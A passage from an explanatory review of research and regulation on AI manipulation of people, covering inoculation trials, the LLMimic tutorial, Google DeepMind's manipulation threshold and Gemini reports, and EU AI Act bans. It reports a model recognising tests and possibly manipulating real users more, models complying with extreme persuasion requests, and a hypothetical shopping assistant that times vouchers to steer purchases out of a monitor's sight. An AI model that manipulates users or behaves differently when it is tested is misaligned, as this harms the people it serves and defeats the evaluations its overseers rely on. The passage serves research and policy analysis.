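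The last row uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly from studies of radar operators. It separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give one answer. The usual measure is:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of manipulative messages flagged as manipulative, the false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages flagged as manipulative, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0, however often they flag messages.

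Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied a related method to five earlier studies of two training games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling true news from fake, but did make them more likely to call any news false. They argue that this could do harm, for example by leading people to reject sound evidence about vaccines.

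The latest meta-analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation did not improve this ability and made people more inclined to call information false.

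The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments all come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them won't remove it. Stafford still thinks better of inoculation because of the new analysis, but he notes that an independent experiment in 2024 found that inoculation made people more suspicious and no better at telling misinformation from reliable information. Training probably helps people spot a technique in material like the examples they trained on, but whether it makes them better judges of what they meet online is still in dispute.

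Better recognition also doesn't always change behaviour. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, inoculation reduced engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of such posts, all written for earlier research. It made no difference with real tweets. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five other studies in which training made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

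### Training against AI persuasion

The inoculation trials above used headlines and posts, which aren't interactive. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations with an AI to test a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic. In the tutorial, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose between two replies to earn a higher reward. They also see how such training can produce biased or manipulative replies.

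The researchers had 274 Americans take the tutorial or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of going along with the AI by 42%, which means a smaller drop in the share of people who did so. For example, 32% of the control group agreed to pay when the AI named no cause, and a 42% cut in the odds would bring this down to about 22%. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and participants knew they wouldn't be paying real money.

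The LLMimic tutorial seems to have improved decisions, but persuasion succeeded less often for the charity as well as for the apparent scam, and Fan, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the AI with no cause, but few people paid that AI, so these averages are unreliable. Scores on a questionnaire about AI knowledge rose but did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear how the tutorial works.

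### Changing the decision itself

Training and warnings both ask people to be more careful. A different approach changes the conditions under which they decide.

**Delays.** The compulsory written reply in the AI Watchdog trial is the closest of these measures to a delay. It lowered compliance from 71.7% to 63.0%, but neither this difference nor the difference from the dismissible warning was significant. Based on the program's error rates, people in that group had to write about 13 replies over 28 exchanges, so they may have grown tired of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a security interface that briefly blocked a risky action, which made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. A single pause before a payment might therefore help more than a pause after every suspicious message.

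In the experiments with several AI advisers, people who had the right answer kept it much more often when at least one adviser agreed with them. A second source can only help in this way if it is independent of the first and people consult it. The hotels in the AI Watchdog trial were real, and participants could look up their ratings and prices on Google, but half of the people without protection still chose the worse hotel. Warnings may help partly by prompting people to check.

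**Forgone payoffs.** One untested proposal for the bandit task is to show players the reward the other square would have given, so that the adversary can't hide rewards. A shopping assistant could similarly show the price and rating of every option alongside its own recommendation. One participant in the LLMimic study asked for side-by-side comparisons of the hotels.

A rule could stop a system from collecting the information it needs to adapt to each user. The competition results give a rough idea of what this might achieve in the bandit task. The best schedules that reacted to players reached about 70%, and the best fixed schedule reached about 65%. Banning any reaction to players' choices would therefore leave about three quarters of the shift away from 50%, because a designer can still exploit what people have in common.

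Limits on personality profiles might achieve even less. Stafford quotes a 2025 meta-analysis by Perla and colleagues, which covered 41 studies and found that online traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality and that messages tailored to personality have a negligible effect on behaviour. The chatbot in the DISARM trial moved people by 15 points without a personal profile.

Monitoring can also conflict with data limits, because a monitor has to read the whole conversation. In one survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that ran a monitor for millions of people could learn who is easiest to steer. The researchers therefore want monitors to run on the user's device, though in their trial Llama ran on a server they controlled.

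### Laying a false trail

In 2021, CSIRO suggested laying a false trail of clicks, which would mislead the system instead of restricting its data. Donnellan reports no test of this idea.

The idea makes some sense in the bandit task, because the adversary depends on predicting the player. But a false click is also a real choice in the game, and it can reduce the player's wins when nobody is manipulating the rewards. Suppose one slot machine pays on 80% of plays and the other on 20%. A player who picks the better one 90% of the time wins on 74% of plays. If the player instead chooses by coin toss on half of the plays to be harder to predict, that falls to 62%.

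Clicking on unwanted web pages to mislead a system takes almost no effort, but it may not work for long, because the system can learn to give more weight to behaviour that is harder to fake, such as purchases or time spent reading. People would also need to know which of their habits to hide, and most participants in the AI Watchdog trial flagged no manipulation even when they were exposed to it. Misleading a chatbot would mean giving it false information, which would also make its honest advice worse.

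False trails are therefore a poor main defence, although they would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask players in a bandit game to choose at random on one trial in five, run the adversary against them, and measure the bias on the other four.

### Which of these measures came from the games?

The measures with the best evidence came from research on chatbots and on resistance to persuasion, not from laboratory games that steer players with rewards. They could have been developed without the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained. AI Watchdog uses categories from DarkBench, a test of how chatbots behave. DISARM's 17 tactics come from a list that researchers drew up for conversations with manipulative chatbots. Inoculation dates from 1961, and the political warnings draw on a theory from the 1990s that people resist influence once they recognise it.

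None of these trials tested the safeguards that follow more directly from the games, which are forgone payoffs, breaks during a dull task and false trails. The competition's comparison of fixed and reactive schedules helps in judging limits on data, but it did not test a safeguard. So far, mapping weaknesses with games has produced ideas for protecting people but little evidence that the ideas work.

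Researchers could connect the two lines of research by telling some bandit players beforehand that a program may place rewards to make one square look better, then running the same adversary against everyone. If the warning reduced the bias from 70% to near 60%, an easy measure that works in conversation would also work on a weakness found in a game. If the bias stayed at 70%, players would probably need to see the rewards they were missing, because they could know about the manipulation without knowing where those rewards were.

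## Safety tests and laws that draw on this research

Google DeepMind now uses experiments on people to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Both the company's safety threshold and the EU's ban depend on serious harm, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. Someone therefore has to judge from small, harmless effects whether an AI could cause serious harm.

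### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), is organised around Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Additional harm means harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. This definition fits the company's experiments, which used flip cards as the control.

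Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The April version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that could escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that pressured many users into small, unwanted purchases could therefore stay below every threshold in the framework.

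Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs early-warning tests. Each critical level has an alert threshold below it. The gap should be wide enough that if one model tests under the alert threshold, no later model will pass the critical level before the next round of tests. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and draw up a response. They may simply adjust the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

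A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards, a written argument that it is safe, and internal approval before public release. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This comparison makes sense as a way to measure the extra risk from one release, but it could also let every company justify its own release by citing the others' models.

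The framework recommends only moderate security against theft for a highly manipulative model, because Google DeepMind reasons that manipulation causes harm fairly slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways. The trials of warnings and training only partly support the second reason, since the best results came from short sessions and no trial showed protection against a determined manipulator over months.

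### How an experiment becomes a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. The company used a study of 610 people in the UK, an early part of the research that Akbulut and colleagues later published in full. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, but it wasn't significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Because the threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model, the company relied mainly on the result for beliefs and behaviour and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold.

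The study found no significant difference between the two models, which is fairly weak evidence that they are equally manipulative. If 421 people talked to each model, the largest number consistent with the report, and about half changed their views, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten percentage points. It could easily have missed a smaller one.

The next model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the largest odds ratio for a change in belief, compared with the control, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who read flip cards changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 61% of those who talked to the AI did, roughly twice the share.

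Google DeepMind says a ratio of 3.6 was below the alert threshold but does not say what ratio would have reached it, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

The ratio also depends on how persuasive the flip cards are. The percentages that Akbulut and colleagues found for strengthened views under explicit steering show how much this matters:

| Topic | AI conversation | Flip cards | Odds ratio |
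|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Finance | 49% | 17% | 4.7 |
| Health | 59% | 58% | 1.0 |

Finance has by far the highest ratio, mainly because its cards were so weak. Better cards would lower the ratio without making the model any safer. The finance figure is also higher than the maximum of 3.6 reported for the same model at release. The release study probably didn't cover finance, because it measured behaviour through petitions and donations, the tasks used for public policy. A company that tests only one topic could miss the one where its model has the most influence.

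Even a perfect measure of changed minds would not show how much of the change came from manipulation. The release report calls its measure "manipulative efficacy", whereas Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary persuasion may account for part of it. The ratio also cannot show whether the model would cause severe harm. To assess that, experts must judge who might misuse the model, on how many people and for what purpose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes several of the April changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

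### The later Gemini models

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again reported that the model had some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour but stayed below the alert threshold. It cautioned that tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that someone misusing it could work on a much larger scale. The human studies used one-to-one conversations, so they provide little evidence about campaigns that run thousands of accounts at once.

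The company released a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. According to the summary quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or the tracked level for evading human oversight. The summary doesn't list manipulation among these risks. The omission suggests that the company was less worried about manipulation, but it isn't a test result and can't be used to compare Argon's influence on people with Gemini 3 Pro's.

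Mowshowitz also reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when someone is testing it. This matters most for measures of propensity, because a model that behaves well only because it has spotted a test may use more manipulative tactics with real users. Efficacy tests are less affected when researchers instruct the model to persuade, although it could still hold back.

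### How other companies treat persuasion

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before release under its Preparedness Framework. It stopped in April 2025 and said it would instead monitor for manipulation after release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI explained that it would handle the risk outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that a company can measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits poorly because its effects usually build up slowly.

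In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind faced much the same uncertainty but adopted a threshold, which it called exploratory. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

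A developer's formal threshold for manipulation doesn't necessarily make its model more cautious. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without attempts to bypass its safeguards, although its developer was the only one of the three with a manipulation threshold.

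The external testers in the Gemini 3 Pro report had reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two tests may have used different requests and different criteria for harm. Neither measured whether the responses would have changed anyone's mind.

### What EU law prohibits

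Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions are met:

- **Technique:** an AI system uses subliminal techniques that a person isn't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion:** the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
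- **Decision:** as a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Harm:** the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. "Vulnerability" has a narrower meaning here than in research on games. Nearly everyone who plays the bandit task is affected by not seeing the rewards they miss, so exploiting this weakness alone would not fall under (b).

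In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets both bans. Under the guidelines, a technique can count as manipulative even if no human planned it, for example if the system learned it by exploiting human feedback during training. That would cover a commercial version of the model that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The factors for judging whether harm is significant include how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up.

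The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models underneath such products. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. For manipulation, the chapter mainly covers influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so they have to assess this risk for the EU even if their own frameworks set no threshold for it.

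The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to impose fines since that August. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Few, if any, cases have been decided under either ban, so it is hard to predict how strictly regulators and courts will apply the tests.

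### A shopping assistant on trial

In a hypothetical app, an AI assistant helps people reorder coffee. It offers two brands of equal quality, but Brand A costs €1 more and earns the company a higher profit. Over 100 purchases, the assistant attaches a small voucher to each brand 25 times. Customers find out whether a brand carried a voucher only after buying it. The company trained the assistant on purchase records to time the vouchers so that people buy Brand A as often as possible. It learns to put Brand B's vouchers on days when the customer will probably buy Brand A.

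This example applies the bandit task to buying coffee. The assistant says nothing false, and could truthfully tell customers that both brands have the same number of vouchers. If customers would otherwise split their purchases evenly, and the schedule works as well as it did in the game, they would buy Brand A 70 times instead of 50 and pay €20 more.

| What a regulator must prove under (a) | What an experiment could contribute | What other evidence is needed |
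|---|---|---|
| The product is an AI system | Nothing | How the company built the software |
| The technique is manipulative | Hidden timing can create a false impression of the brands | The training objective and internal messages |
| It impairs informed decisions | People misjudge which brand offers more vouchers | What customers knew and could check |
| It changes decisions | People choose Brand A more often than with random timing | The same comparison among real customers |
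| It causes significant harm | Very little | Customers' bills, debts and complaints |

The first element matters because the Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. RaCaS, the winning program in the Choice Engineering Competition, consisted entirely of such rules. If the coffee app used similar rules and no AI, it might fall outside the Act, even though it would have the same effect on customers.

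An experiment would be most useful for testing the technique and its effect on decisions. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive vouchers either on the trained schedule or at random times, then ask which brand seemed to offer more. If people on the trained schedule wrongly said Brand A and bought more of it, the regulator would have good evidence that the timing could mislead them. A third group that saw both brands' vouchers after every purchase could show whether hidden information caused the effect.

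But this would only prove that the tactic can work. Real customers may have a favourite brand, compare prices or ignore vouchers. The company's own trials would be better evidence, and a regulator should ask for those before commissioning a laboratory study. Even those trials would show only the average effect. If Brand A's share rose from 50% to 70%, 50 of every 70 purchases of it could have happened anyway, and nobody could know which ones the schedule had caused.

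Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. An extra €20 over 100 purchases is unlikely to count as significant harm to one customer, and the loss would be only €2 if the real-life effect were two percentage points. A regulator could argue that if a million customers each lost €20, the total would be €20 million. This argument has some force because the Act mentions harm to groups, and scale and cumulative effects are relevant under the guidelines. Still, many tiny losses may not be the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. The Act's introductory text also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

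Laboratory results could even help the company. People steered by RaCaS found about as many rewards as they could have expected from tossing a coin, so a defence lawyer could argue that the tactic changed their choices without leaving them worse off than chance. The regulator could reply that players who explored more earned more, and that coffee drinkers pay more for Brand A. The second claim is about the product, though, so it needs evidence from outside the game.

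The case would be much stronger if the assistant steered people towards expensive credit instead of coffee, because one bad loan can cause serious financial harm. If the assistant took advantage of customers who were already in debt, Article 5(1)(b) might apply as well, which would not require the regulator to prove that the technique was manipulative. An experiment with ordinary online volunteers would show little about how people in debt respond.

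Consumer law is probably a better route for the coffee app. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can prohibit a practice that falls short of professional standards and is likely to materially distort an average consumer's purchases. It does not require significant harm, so experiments showing that a practice changes people's choices could do more to establish a violation.

### Judging the tactic or the result

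The coffee case is awkward because the tactic looks wrong even if nobody loses much. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds. They argue that pre-release tests should cover both. Developers can observe a model's tactics before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas a rule based only on outcomes may not apply until someone has been harmed.

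There are good reasons not to judge tactics alone. The frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds about public policy, and people often disagree about whether a message is manipulative. A strict ban on tactics could cover a charity's emotional appeal or a shop's countdown to the end of a genuine sale. It could also miss the coffee app, where the manipulation lies in the timing of the vouchers, so a monitor that read the assistant's messages would find nothing wrong.

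Judging outcomes focuses attention on harmful cases and leaves room for harmless persuasion. Google DeepMind gives a more practical reason in its framework, which is that the framework deals with what models can do. But outcomes don't show how a change came about. A model that persuades people with sound evidence could get the same odds ratio as one that deceives them, and the first might deserve no restriction.

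The requirement of significant harm makes sense for a ban that carries very large fines, but it is a poor guide to what companies should test before release, when the harm has not happened yet. For a system like the coffee assistant, the most useful evidence before release is the objective the company trained it on, the information it hides from customers, and a randomised comparison with a version that doesn't adapt to them. A regulator could require all three without first showing that anyone had suffered significant harm.
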